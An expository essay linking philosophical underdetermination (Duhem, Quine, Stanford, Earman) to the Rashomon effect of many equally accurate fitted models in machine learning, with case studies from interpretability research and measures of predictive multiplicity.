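# Underdetermination of theory by evidence and the multiplicity of equally good fitted models

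## Theories, fitted models and the question about machine concepts

Underdetermination occurs when the evidence does not settle which of several theories to believe. The physicist Pierre Duhem described it for physics in the early twentieth century, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge. Statistics has a similar problem, which Leo Breiman drew attention to in 2001 and called the Rashomon effect. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes this effect as the existence of many different but equally good models.

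Both problems arise together in machine learning. A computer model may predict the weather or the swing of a pendulum about as well as human science does, yet rely on categories and variables that no scientist uses. Is such a model a rival to the human theory, or the same theory in an unfamiliar notation?

### When evidence leaves a question open

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* begins with an example in which someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. Knowing the total, we can rule out six oranges, which would cost $12, but we can't tell whether the shopper bought one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two. Rechecking the total or the prices would not help, but counting the fruit would, because the four possible baskets hold nine, eight, seven and six pieces.

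In science the candidates are theories, which are sets of claims about some part of the world, often including parts that nobody can observe directly. A theory has checkable consequences, and the evidence is the observations that bear on them. Suppose children who play violent video games more often also behave more aggressively in the playground. The games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or a third factor such as bullying may cause both. All three theories predict the correlation, so we can't tell from the correlation alone which is correct.

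Further evidence might break the tie. Philosophers call underdetermination transient when the evidence so far leaves a tie that later evidence could break, and permanent when no possible evidence could break it. Permanent underdetermination arises when two theories are empirically equivalent, meaning that they make the same predictions about everything observable. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's standard example comes from Newton. Newton's laws give exactly the same predictions whether the universe as a whole stands still or drifts at a constant velocity, and observers inside it cannot detect the drift. The tie in the shopping case is not permanent in this sense, even if the shopper has eaten the fruit and thrown away the receipt, because somebody could have counted the fruit.

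*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), which explains underdetermination to machine-learning researchers, limits it to explanations that are mutually incompatible. "One orange and eight apples" and "eight apples and one orange" are both consistent with the same grocery bill, but they aren't rival explanations because they describe the same purchase. Such sameness can be much harder to establish for theories. Two formulations are theoretically equivalent if they make the same claims about the world, including its unobservable parts. Two theories can therefore be empirically equivalent without being theoretically equivalent. For example, a universe at rest and a drifting universe look alike from inside, but on Newton's own understanding of space they are different universes.

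### What it is to fit a model

Fitting a model, as MIT's *Intro to Machine Learning* sets it out, starts with a choice of model class. This is a set of candidate formulas that share a form and differ only in some adjustable numbers, the parameters. Straight lines are a simple class: the prediction for an input x is θx + θ₀, and each choice of θ and θ₀ gives a different line. The modeller also chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction misses. A common one is the square of the difference between the predicted and the true value. An algorithm then searches for the parameters Θ that make the average loss on the training data as small as possible:

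training error = (1/n) × Σ L(h(xᵢ; Θ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is the input in the i-th example, yᵢ is the recorded answer, h is the model's formula and L is the loss.

A small training error does not show that a model will predict well, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and most of them would be useless for predicting the next point. A model can fit the accidental details of its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones. Modellers therefore hold back some data as a test set and judge the fitted model by its loss on that set.

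The loss is calculated from a model's output and the right answer, not from the variables, features and steps the model uses to get from input to prediction. Suppose every house in a town has exactly one room per 20 square metres. One model prices a house at $3,000 per square metre and ignores the rooms. Another prices it at $60,000 per room and ignores the area. Their losses are identical on every house in the town, in both the training set and the test set, but they would give different prices for a house with one enormous room. A third model multiplies the area by 1,000 and by 2,000 separately, then adds the two results. It takes different steps from the first model but gives the same price for every possible house, so no prediction could distinguish them.

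Large neural networks leave far more room for such differences than models of house prices do. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, describes models that process data in substantially different ways but have indistinguishable accuracy on held-out data. According to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), just changing the random starting values of the parameters, or the order in which the examples arrive, typically yields a distinct network with nearly the same performance. Researchers call the set of near-best models the Rashomon set. It contains every model in a chosen class whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the lowest loss in that class. If the lowest loss is 0.100 and ε is 0.005, the set contains every model in the class with a loss of 0.105 or less.

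D'Amour compares this to a lack of identification. A model is identifiable when the data and stated assumptions fix its parameters or hidden variables uniquely, or at least up to harmless relabelling. D'Amour calls the comparison with causal theories inexact, and *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in scientific discovery, gives one reason for caution. It distinguishes between many formulas that predict the same outcome from the same measurements and many mechanisms in the world that could have produced those measurements. The Rashomon effect concerns the formulas, and choosing a different model class can reduce their number, but philosophers have mostly worried about the mechanisms.

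### What a network learns

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, which feeds into the next layer. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the people who design the training procedure specify how the model learns, not what it learns. Finding out what it has learned requires a separate investigation.

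What a model learns is usually called a "feature", but the word is ambiguous. In statistics, a feature is a property of the input, such as a house's age. In research on the insides of networks, it can mean either a pattern of activation or what that pattern stands for, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the vehicle and the content respectively. "Concept" has no settled meaning either. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and leaves out irrelevant information. They look for it as a direction in the network's internal space, which amounts to a fixed weighting of many activations. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) say that an internal structure represents a distinction only if its variation reliably tracks some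 regularity and it takes part in the model's computation. On this usage, a learned concept is a distinction that the network both registers and uses, whether or not humans have a word for it.

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, offers an example of such concepts. It learned from 40 years of reconstructed weather records, and it matches or sometimes exceeds the accuracy of traditional solvers based on the equations of physics. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, examined its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation pattern as a sum of 32 entries from a learned dictionary of 4,096. One entry was active around tropical cyclones in every major ocean basin. As a cyclone detector, it scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.01 for the best single neuron. When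 MacMillan and Ouellette increased the entry's activation, GraphCast forecast a stronger storm, so the model was using the distinction to make its forecasts.

Two further entries rose and fell with Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no ice data, but the evidence for this link is only a correlation. Some entries followed the grid of points on which GraphCast does its calculations and matched nothing in the atmosphere. A network's internal distinctions can thus reflect either the weather or the way its engineers built it, and only those that reflect the weather could compete with a meteorologist's.

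### Two ways of sorting the same world

A pendulum is a clearer case because everyone agrees on the human description. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict the next frames of a video from the current ones. Each frame contained 49,152 numbers, but the state of a swinging pendulum can be described with two. Physicists ordinarily use the arm's angle and angular velocity. Their method determined from the video that two variables were enough, then trained a network to compress its description into two variables, without specifying which two.

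Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024), in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, tried to identify the learned variables by searching for formulas that would express them in terms of angle and angular velocity. The search failed for variables learned by the earlier method, where the best formulas had a mean squared error of 0.34. Zhang and colleagues then trained their own network with an added penalty on variables that change abruptly, and the error for its variables was 0.006. Both networks learned from observations of the same pendulum, but they described it with different variables, and only the second network's variables resembled the ones we use.

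How common such mismatches will be is disputed. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, take it as a premise that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept such as sentiment. Against the view that this difference will shrink and finally vanish as models grow, they argue that machines with superhuman abilities are more likely to widen it.

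### The possible readings, and an order for checking them

If a machine and a human science both predict a subject well but divide it into different concepts, the two may be one theory in two notations, one may be better, both may be valid, or they may lack the common terms needed for a comparison. Some of these possibilities are much easier to test than others, which suggests an order for testing them.

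The first step is to compare predictions. If the machine predicts better than the theory, on the same data and by the same loss, the two are not empirically equivalent and there is no tie to explain. But the machine may predict better in some cases and worse in others. Weather models like GraphCast do very well overall, but MacMillan and Ouellette cite arguments that such models can fail on extremes. Better predictions also don't guarantee better concepts. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, point to an experiment in which networks predicted the paths of planets accurately without having learned Newtonian mechanics.

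If two descriptions predict equally well, the next step is to look for a translation, a rule that converts each description into the other without losing information. Degrees and radians can be translated in this way. For the pendulum, Chen and colleagues, and later Zhang and colleagues, suggest kinetic and potential energy as an alternative to angle and angular velocity. The angle and angular velocity determine the two energies, but the energies do not determine the angle and angular velocity, because kinetic energy depends on the square of the velocity and potential energy is the same at equal angles to the left and to the right. Someone who knew only the two energies could not tell which side the pendulum was on, or whether it was rising or falling.

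Failing to find a translation between two theories is weaker evidence that they differ than showing that translation loses information. If two sets of variables each fix the pendulum's state completely, some rule must connect them, although it may be far too irregular for any short formula to express. If a lossless translation exists and covers the claims about unobservable things as well as the predictions, the two are the same theory.

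Where none exists, the question becomes whether further evidence would separate the two. The house-price models agreed on the houses in town but disagreed about one that nobody had yet built. That kind of tie is temporary, and the sensible course is to find the case on which the rivals differ. If no possible evidence would separate them, the tie is permanent, and the two may be equally valid. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) describes a hypothetical alien civilisation whose science is empirically equivalent to ours but formally unrecognisable. Someone may still hold that one of the two is true and that we shall never know which.

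Each of these checks requires a shared standard, either a way of scoring predictions or a language in which to state both sets of claims. Without one, the two are incommensurable, which is a stronger condition than being hard to translate. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls machine concepts "alien concepts" if they are effectively untranslatable into human ones. Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers could locate such a concept, measure it and intervene on it without being able to say what it means. Even then, the machine's predictions could be scored against ours. Comparison is easy in chess because humans and machines play by the same rules and are judged by the same result. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, and chose ones that carried information missing from human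 play. Four grandmasters who studied examples became better at finding the program's moves. Comparison is harder for fluid motion. MacMillan and Ouellette note that specialists disagree about what counts as a coherent structure in a flow, with some definitions based on how material moves together and others on how well a pattern compresses or predicts.

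## How far evidence fails to pick out one theory

Duhem pointed out that when an experimenter's prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it must be wrong, but the failure alone does not show which. Later philosophers separated this problem from the question of whether several theories can fit the same evidence.

### Who or what to blame for a failed prediction

A hypothesis in physics hardly ever yields a prediction by itself. The physicist has to add assumptions about the objects under study, their surroundings and the instruments. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, illustrates this with an experiment on polarised light. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibrations in a polarised ray run parallel to its plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45° should interfere with the incoming beam and produce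 alternating light and dark bands. No bands appeared, so Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong.

But Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of its vibrations. Henri Poincaré showed that anyone who measured intensity by the average potential energy instead could keep Neumann's hypothesis and still account for the missing bands. In logical terms, the prediction O follows from the hypothesis H only in combination with auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ:

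if H and A₁ and … and Aₙ, then O

If O is false, at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false, but logic alone does not determine which. Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to locate an illness from its effects on the whole body. A watchmaker has an easier job because he can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

Nineteenth-century astronomers faced this choice twice. Uranus did not follow the path they had calculated from Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the laws and gave up the assumption that no planet lay beyond Uranus. They calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also departed from the calculations, and in 1859 Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Several people reported seeing Vulcan, but it did not exist. The error was in Newton's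 theory. Einstein's general relativity, which treats gravity as the curvature of spacetime, gave the right orbit without an extra planet.

Tulodziecki's *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* describes Newton's physics with the hypothetical planet Vulcan and Einstein's physics without it as underdetermined by the evidence until 1919, when Arthur Eddington measured how far the sun displaced the apparent positions of stars during an eclipse. The underdetermination was transient because the two theories already predicted different displacements and only the measurement was missing.

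Duhem thought that some repairs to a theory are unreasonable. A physicist can defend a failing theory forever without breaking any rule of logic, but Duhem thought that those with good sense eventually stop. His example was Jean-Baptiste Biot, who defended the particle theory of light through many modifications before giving it up. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that some people have more of it than others. He also limited his argument to sciences that rely on mathematical theory. A physiologist who cuts a nerve root to find out whether a limb stops moving can see the result without relying on such a theory.

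### Quine's web of belief

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) dropped this limit. On his account, all our beliefs, from geography to logic, form a single fabric that touches experience only along its edges. Suppose we believe there are brick houses on Elm Street, but we go there and see none. Normally we would give up the belief. But we could decide instead that we had come to the wrong street, were mistaken about what brick looks like, or were hallucinating. Any of these changes would make our beliefs fit what we saw.

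Quine concluded that people can hold any statement true whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs, and that no statement is immune to revision, including the laws of logic. He mentions a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by abandoning the law of the excluded middle, according to which either a statement or its negation is true.

Quine thought that when we choose among these revisions, we prefer simple laws and try to disturb our existing beliefs as little as possible. We accept even physical objects for this kind of reason, in his view. He believed in them and not in Homer's gods, but he regarded both as "posits", things that people assume in order to organise experience, with physical objects merely being much better for that purpose. He described the conceptual scheme of science as a tool for predicting future experience from past experience, which would also describe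 a fitted model.

The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that Quine had shown only what people can believe, not what it is reasonable for them to believe. Someone who blames every failed prediction on hallucination may break no law of logic, but does break the ordinary rules of good reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers on Quine's behalf that those rules are also beliefs in the web, so Laudan cannot assume they are fixed. This answer makes Quine hard to refute, but does not show that blaming hallucination is as good as any other response. Quine himself wrote in 1975 that little is gained by saying we test the whole of science at once.

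Tulodziecki points out that the more of our beliefs we are willing to revise, the more extreme the underdetermination becomes. In the nineteenth century Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, although the particle theory implied the opposite. A defender of the particle theory could have questioned the rotating mirror in Foucault's apparatus, which would have given physicists something to investigate. A defender willing to revise more beliefs could have denied that causes come before their effects, or accused French scientists of a conspiracy, but neither objection would have given physicists anything to investigate.

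### Several theories for one body of evidence

The problem described so far, which the Encyclopedia calls holist underdetermination, is how to decide which of a set of beliefs to revise when a prediction fails. Contrastive underdetermination concerns how many theories a given body of evidence supports.

Solving either problem would still leave the other. Suppose Foucault's experiment had shown that light does not consist of particles. Duhem asked why it would then have to consist of waves, as many physicists would have inferred. Refuting one hypothesis proves another only if the two exhaust the possibilities, as a statement and its negation do in geometry, and physicists can never be sure that they have listed every possibility. Twentieth-century physics supported Duhem's caution by attributing both wave-like and particle-like behaviour to light. Conversely, if we knew that only one theory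 fitted the evidence, we would still not know which of its assumptions to give up when it next failed a test.

Holism does not guarantee that rivals exist either. *Underdetermination in Science*, a survey of the debate, notes that even if we can test hypotheses only in groups, we might still eliminate every group but one.

Contrastive underdetermination is the form that matters for fitted models. When a neural network makes an error in training, the algorithm calculates how much each parameter contributed to the loss and adjusts all of them by a fixed rule, so nobody has to decide which parameters are at fault. After training, the models in a Rashomon set are rivals that the same data support about equally well. Holism becomes relevant again mainly when the data are in doubt. For example, if a good model misclassifies a photograph, the photograph may have the wrong label.

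### Attempts to give every theory an equal

Science would suffer little if only a few theories had rivals that fit the evidence equally well, so philosophers have looked for an argument that covers all theories. Tulodziecki sets out this argument with two premises. The first is that every theory has empirically equivalent rivals that contradict it. The second is that only observable evidence can give us reason to believe one theory rather than another. If both are true, we never have good reason to believe a scientific theory rather than these rivals. Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked both premises in 1991, but defenders of the argument have put most of their effort into proving that the rivals exist.

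An analogy with curves makes the idea plausible. Suppose we measure some quantity y at x = 1, 2 and 3 and get 1, 2 and 3. The straight line y = x fits these measurements perfectly. So does every curve of the form

y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

whatever number we choose for c, because the added term is zero at all three points. At x = 4 the formula gives 4 + 6c. If we then measure y there and get 4, we can rule out every value of c except zero. But we can now multiply the added term by (x − 4), and we have infinitely many new rivals that fit all four measurements.

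Belot (2022) explains in *Gravity and Grace* that the situation may be less hopeless than it sounds. If the curve has no jumps and our measurements gradually fill in the whole line, some methods of guessing will bring us as close as we like to the right curve. If we can only measure at positive values of x, no method can guarantee the right curve for negative values, even with unlimited data. We can reduce the first kind of underdetermination by continuing to measure, but the second kind is permanent.

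The Encyclopedia treats the curve-fitting analogy with caution because scientists rarely arrive at fundamental theories by drawing curves through points. But the analogy applies almost literally to fitted models, since a trained network is a curve, or the equivalent in very many dimensions, that passes through or near a finite number of data points. If the model class is rich enough, it is mathematically certain that there are endless rivals, but it is uncertain how many of them would also agree on new data.

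In van Fraassen's example of the drifting universe, the rival theories fit all possible data equally well. Newton's gravitational forces depend on the distances between bodies, and forces produce accelerations. Adding the same constant velocity v to everything changes neither the distances nor the accelerations, so each value of v gives a separate theory with the same observable consequences. Newton believed that v was zero but knew that no experiment could confirm it. The philosopher John Earman found the example uninteresting because all these theories share the same account of space, time and motion.

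The philosopher André Kukla offered recipes for turning any theory T into a rival that no observation could ever rule out in favour of T. One produces the theory that T holds while somebody is observing and that the universe follows different laws the rest of the time. Another, which Kukla attributes to van Fraassen, produces the claim that all of T's observable consequences are true but T itself is false. In a third, another species has built an exact copy of our universe that depends on a machine, which they occasionally switch off for repairs.

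Kyle Stanford, who wrote the Encyclopedia's article, rejects both approaches. In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001), he argues that general recipes like Kukla's merely replace underdetermination with older philosophical puzzles, versions of Descartes's suggestion that an evil demon might be producing all our experiences. Any reason these puzzles give us to doubt that electrons exist is equally a reason to doubt that tables do, so they reveal no special weakness in science.

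He objects to van Fraassen's example on different grounds. Each Newtonian rival adds a claim about absolute velocity to a theory that implies we could have no evidence for such a claim. A sensible Newtonian would leave the claim out, and then the rivals would no longer disagree about anything. Even someone who picked the wrong velocity would still be right about nearly everything else.

Other critics complain that Kukla's rivals are parasitic on T, because nobody can work out what they predict without first working out what T predicts. This is a real defect, but it does not always make such a rival unreasonable. Sometimes we know that a theory predicts well but have good grounds for thinking its explanation wrong, and then we ought to believe the rival claim that T's consequences are true but T is false. Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is milder, since it holds only that we need not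 believe a theory's claims about unobservable things.

Across these attempts, Tulodziecki finds that a proof covering every theory in advance has to rely on constructions like Kukla's, which threaten all knowledge equally, while an example specific enough to worry scientists applies only to the theory it was found for.

### Serious cases from physics

In 1993 Earman gave two examples of the specific kind, the first of which concerns gravity. In Newton's theory, planets travel in curved orbits because a force pulls them away from the straight lines they would otherwise follow. In the alternative theory there is no gravitational force. Spacetime is curved, and a planet follows the straightest path through it. This is possible because gravity accelerates every body at a given place equally, whatever the body is made of, so a theorist can treat its effect as a property of the place. The alternative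 resembles general relativity but, unlike general relativity, makes exactly the same predictions as Newton's theory.

The two theories seem to differ about what exists, since only one includes a gravitational force. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, John Norton has argued that they are a single theory in two notations. If he is right, Earman's first example is not a case of underdetermination.

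Earman's second example concerns the topology of space, the way its regions connect overall. A flat sheet of paper and a tube rolled from it have the same geometry in every small patch, but an ant walking straight around the tube will return to where it started, while an ant walking straight on the sheet will not. General relativity also allows universes that are alike in every region an observer can see but connect up differently as a whole. In some of them, light from the regions that would reveal the difference never reaches the observer. Earman pointed out that even an ideal observer who lived forever could not tell such universes apart.

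Belot argues that we probably live in a universe that began hot and dense, looks roughly the same in every direction on large scales, and will go on expanding exponentially. Light from some events in such a universe will never reach us. Belot relies on mathematical results showing that an observer whose instruments have finite precision could know everything about the visible part of such a universe and still not know the universe's topology. John Manchak had earlier reached a more sweeping conclusion, that evidence still fails to pick out one theory even if we assume that the laws we find locally hold everywhere. But Belot warns that Manchak's argument treats as real possibilities some spacetimes that most working scientists would dismiss. Belot's own argument does not rely on those spacetimes.

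Quantum mechanics is another well-known example. In the standard textbook version, a particle generally has no definite position until somebody measures it, and the theory gives only the probability of each result. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their movements. In this theory, the probabilities reflect our ignorance of exactly where the particles started. Given a suitable assumption about those starting positions, the two theories predict the same experimental results. Tulodziecki includes the rival interpretations of quantum mechanics among the genuinely scientific cases, though she says only that evidence will arguably never decide between some of them.

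Some underdetermination that looks permanent turns out to be temporary. Belot gives the example of trying to find out what is inside the Earth by measuring its gravity from outside. A solid ball of uniform density produces the same external gravity as a hollow shell of the same mass. In the nineteenth century George Stokes extended this result by showing that, for any distribution of mass within the Earth and any region of its interior, another distribution leaves that region empty and produces the same external gravity. Even unlimited measurements of external gravity therefore could not determine what is inside the Earth.

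Yet for fifteen years the two GRACE satellites measured the Earth's gravity well enough for scientists to track melting glaciers and groundwater loss month by month. They could do this because they had independent reasons to think that monthly changes in gravity come mainly from water and ice near the surface, which excluded nearly all the other distributions of mass that fit the measurements. Gravity measurements alone could never have excluded them. Cosmic topology seems to allow no similar use of outside evidence, because the observer in that case already has all the evidence that could ever arrive.

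Could we still have reason to believe one side of a permanent tie? Probability theory shows what such a belief would rest on. By Bayes's rule, the relative probability of two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ after we obtain data D is

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

If the hypotheses are empirically equivalent, they give the data the same probability. The first fraction on the right is then 1, and the evidence leaves the ratio unchanged. If we start out thinking H₁ ten times as probable as H₂, we will still think so whatever we observe. Belot concludes that in such cases an initial bias, not the evidence, determines which hypothesis we prefer. He accepts that nobody can learn anything without some initial bias, but he is troubled by a bias that no amount of evidence could correct. He thinks scientific realists have been complacent about this problem, though he does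 not claim that it refutes their view that the success of our theories gives us reason to think them true.

### Producing a rival

The convincing examples of rival theories that no evidence could ever distinguish all come from highly mathematical physics. Most philosophers of science therefore see no reason to give up belief in, say, the germ theory of disease merely because an empirically equivalent rival might exist. Philip Kitcher replied in 1993, "give us a rival explanation", and we can then judge whether it is serious enough to shake our confidence.

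Earman drew the opposite conclusion from the same short list. He thought a few concrete cases should make us worry that we haven't found many more only because we lack imagination. Belot adds a reason to suspect this. Scientists often have to infer a hidden structure from the measurements it produced, and applied mathematicians expect most such problems to have no unique solution, particularly when the system is complicated. Science as a whole tries to infer the structure of the entire world from all our observations, and the world is as complicated as a system can be. This argument shifts some of the burden of proof onto those who expect a unique answer, but it does not supply a rival to any particular theory, which is what Kitcher asked for.

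Machine learning can supply many rival models, but Kitcher asked for rival explanations, and a model that predicts well may not explain anything.

Outside physics, transient ties are easy to find. *Underdetermination in Science* describes a nineteenth-century dispute over the cause of cholera. Some doctors blamed contagion, some blamed inhaling decomposing matter and some blamed heredity. Until the bacterium was discovered, they could not tell from the data which explanation was right. In another example, hungry chimpanzees begged from a trainer who was facing them but not from one who had turned away. They may have understood that the trainer had to see them, or just learned that trainers who face them are more likely to hand over food. Further tests could distinguish between these explanations, so ties like this do not seem to threaten science in general.

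### Theories that nobody has thought of

Stanford agrees with Kitcher that most theories have no known rival that fits the evidence as well. But he thinks a rival can undermine our belief in a theory even if it is unknown and not empirically equivalent to the theory, as long as the evidence we have now supports it about as well. If such a rival usually exists when we decide what to believe, then each case of underdetermination is transient, but new cases keep arising.

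In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill wrote that besides the two hypotheses that may both account for the known facts, there are probably a thousand others that our minds are "unfitted to conceive" because nothing in our experience resembles them. A fitted model could in principle be one of these inconceivable hypotheses, since the training algorithm does not depend on what people can conceive.

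Stanford's evidence is historical. Mechanics moved from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then to Newton's, and then to today's theories. At each stage, he argues, the evidence that people took to support the theory of the time also supported the later ones, which nobody had yet imagined. He maintains that this happened repeatedly in virtually every field, and infers that our own evidence probably also supports theories we haven't imagined. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006), he calls this the most substantial threat to scientific realism.

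The detailed cases in Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. In his theory of pangenesis, Darwin proposed that the parts of a parent's body give off tiny particles, which pass to the offspring and build similar parts there. The facts he knew also fitted the idea that hereditary material shapes both bodies, so that parent and child resemble each other because they have a common cause. According to Stanford, Darwin never conceived of this idea, and failed to grasp it even when his cousin Francis Galton put it to him.

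A younger colleague who had discussed heredity with Darwin from 1874 onwards later contradicted this, writing that Darwin did have the idea in mind as a logical possibility and wanted experiments that would exclude it. The colleague spent more than five years on such experiments, all of which failed. We should not rely too heavily on this recollection, because the colleague admired Darwin and was annoyed that someone else had received the credit. But it illustrates a difficulty with Stanford's method, which requires him to show that past scientists never thought of an alternative, rather than that they thought of it and set it aside. The records of what they considered are often poor.

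*Underdetermination in Science* raises two further doubts. Historians may not find enough cases, from enough sciences, to support a conclusion about science in general. New evidence has also settled many of the best-known cases, and it is unclear whether others will keep replacing them. A realist might add that today's theories are far more successful than those of Darwin's time. Stanford's defenders can answer that today's theorists are still human, with much the same limits on what they can imagine. That answer is strongest for theories that scientists accept mainly because they have eliminated every alternative they could think of. It is weaker where scientists can check a claim more directly, as they now can with many claims about how genes pass from parent to child. Stanford himself concedes that history can provide only fallible evidence for his conclusion, not the kind of proof Kukla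 was looking for.

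## How many fitted models are equally good

Statisticians who look for rivals to a fitted model almost always find them, though philosophers have struggled to find serious rivals to well-supported theories. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) gives an example from linear regression, which predicts an outcome by adding up several variables, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose an analyst wants the best equation that uses only five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and analysts usually keep the choice with the smallest error. According to Breiman, there are usually many other choices with errors within 1% of the smallest.

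Breiman gave three such equations as examples. Together they contain 14 different variables, and the only one that appears twice has a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. The variables that seem important therefore depend on which equation the analyst sees. Breiman named the effect after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories.

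Other kinds of model behaved the same way. A decision tree makes a prediction by sorting a case through a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 60. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three input variables, starting each run from different small random weights. The runs ended at 32 distinct minima (weight settings that no small change improves), all with about the same test error.

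Statisticians at the time often checked models with pass-or-fail tests. Breiman simulated data with seven input variables and a curved true relationship, and standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. With tests this weak, two models of the same data can both pass and still lead to different conclusions. Breiman preferred to judge models by their errors on new data, but several models can do equally well by that measure too. Averaging many competing models can help. On data about toxic and non-toxic chemicals, such an average was more accurate and more stable than a single four-variable model. But an average over many equations does not give a short list of the variables that matter.

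### Measuring the set of good models

Breiman's 140,000 is the number of candidate equations, and he did not count how many of them do well. Those that do well form the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose loss is at most ε above the lowest in the class. Some researchers multiply the lowest loss by 1 + ε instead of adding ε, and some measure from a reference model, such as a rule a hospital already uses, instead of from the best model. A tolerance of 0.01 can therefore mean different things in different papers.

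Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon ratio as the size of the Rashomon set divided by the size of the whole class. If the class is finite, the ratio can be the fraction of its models that are good. If the parameters vary continuously, the analyst has to measure volumes and may weight some regions more heavily than others, so the ratio depends partly on the analyst's choices. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) reports that on all 19 data sets examined, the ratio fell as the class became more complex. The ratio can fall even while the number of good models rises, if the class grows faster than that number does.

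Neither the number nor the ratio indicates how much the good models differ. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how far a model relies on a variable by scrambling that variable's values among the cases, so that they carry no information about the outcome, and recalculating the loss:

model reliance = loss with the variable scrambled / loss with the data intact

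A model reliance of 1 means that scrambling the variable does not change the loss, and 2 means that scrambling doubles it. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the Rashomon set. If the whole range is well above 1, every good model relies on the variable, but if the range starts at 1, at least one good model does not.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measures how the predictions of competing models differ from those of a baseline model, usually the most accurate one. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competing model disagrees with the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if we replaced the baseline with a single competing model.

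Their smallest example has 100 cases and two yes-or-no variables. The 50 cases in which exactly one variable is "yes" are positive, and the other 50 are negative. No straight line separates the two groups, and the best linear classifiers get 25 cases wrong. Four classifiers do this well, each misclassifying a different quarter of the cases. Any two of them disagree about 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. Whichever one is the baseline, every case gets a different prediction from at least one of the other three, so the ambiguity is 100%. Because the four error rates are equal, the discrepancy and ambiguity are this high even at a tolerance of zero.

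Accuracy limits how large the discrepancy can be. When there are only two possible answers, two models that disagree about a case cannot both be right, so the share of cases on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (baseline error) + ε

In the example, the limit is 2 × 25%, or 50%, which the four classifiers reach. If the baseline made no errors, every model with the same score would make the same predictions on those cases.

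Real data sets fall between these extremes. Marx and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to 5,380 records from the COMPAS data, which researchers use to study predictions of whether people will be arrested again. The best classifier misclassified 32.7% of the training cases. Among classifiers with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, one disagreed with the best classifier on 17% of the predictions, and 44% of people would have received a different prediction from at least one. The latter percentage, called ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53% across eight data sets on reoffending and failure to appear in court.

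They found these figures by searching directly for the classifiers that disagreed most with the baseline. When they instead trained 1,100 classifiers by varying the settings of a standard method, the ambiguity was only 10% and the discrepancy was 7%. An analyst who tries a few ordinary methods and gets similar answers has therefore not shown that the good models agree.

The measures also don't always rise and fall together. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found the largest discrepancy in data on rearrest but the largest ambiguity in data on sleep apnoea. Both measures changed considerably when the researchers defined good performance differently.

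### Counting decision trees

For some classes of model, a computer can find every member of the Rashomon set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this for small decision trees. Even ten yes-or-no features allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees of depth four or less, too many to check one at a time. The paper's algorithm builds trees piece by piece. For each partly built tree, it calculates the score the tree would have if the unfinished branches made as few errors as possible. If even that score is too poor, the algorithm discards every tree that begins in the same way.

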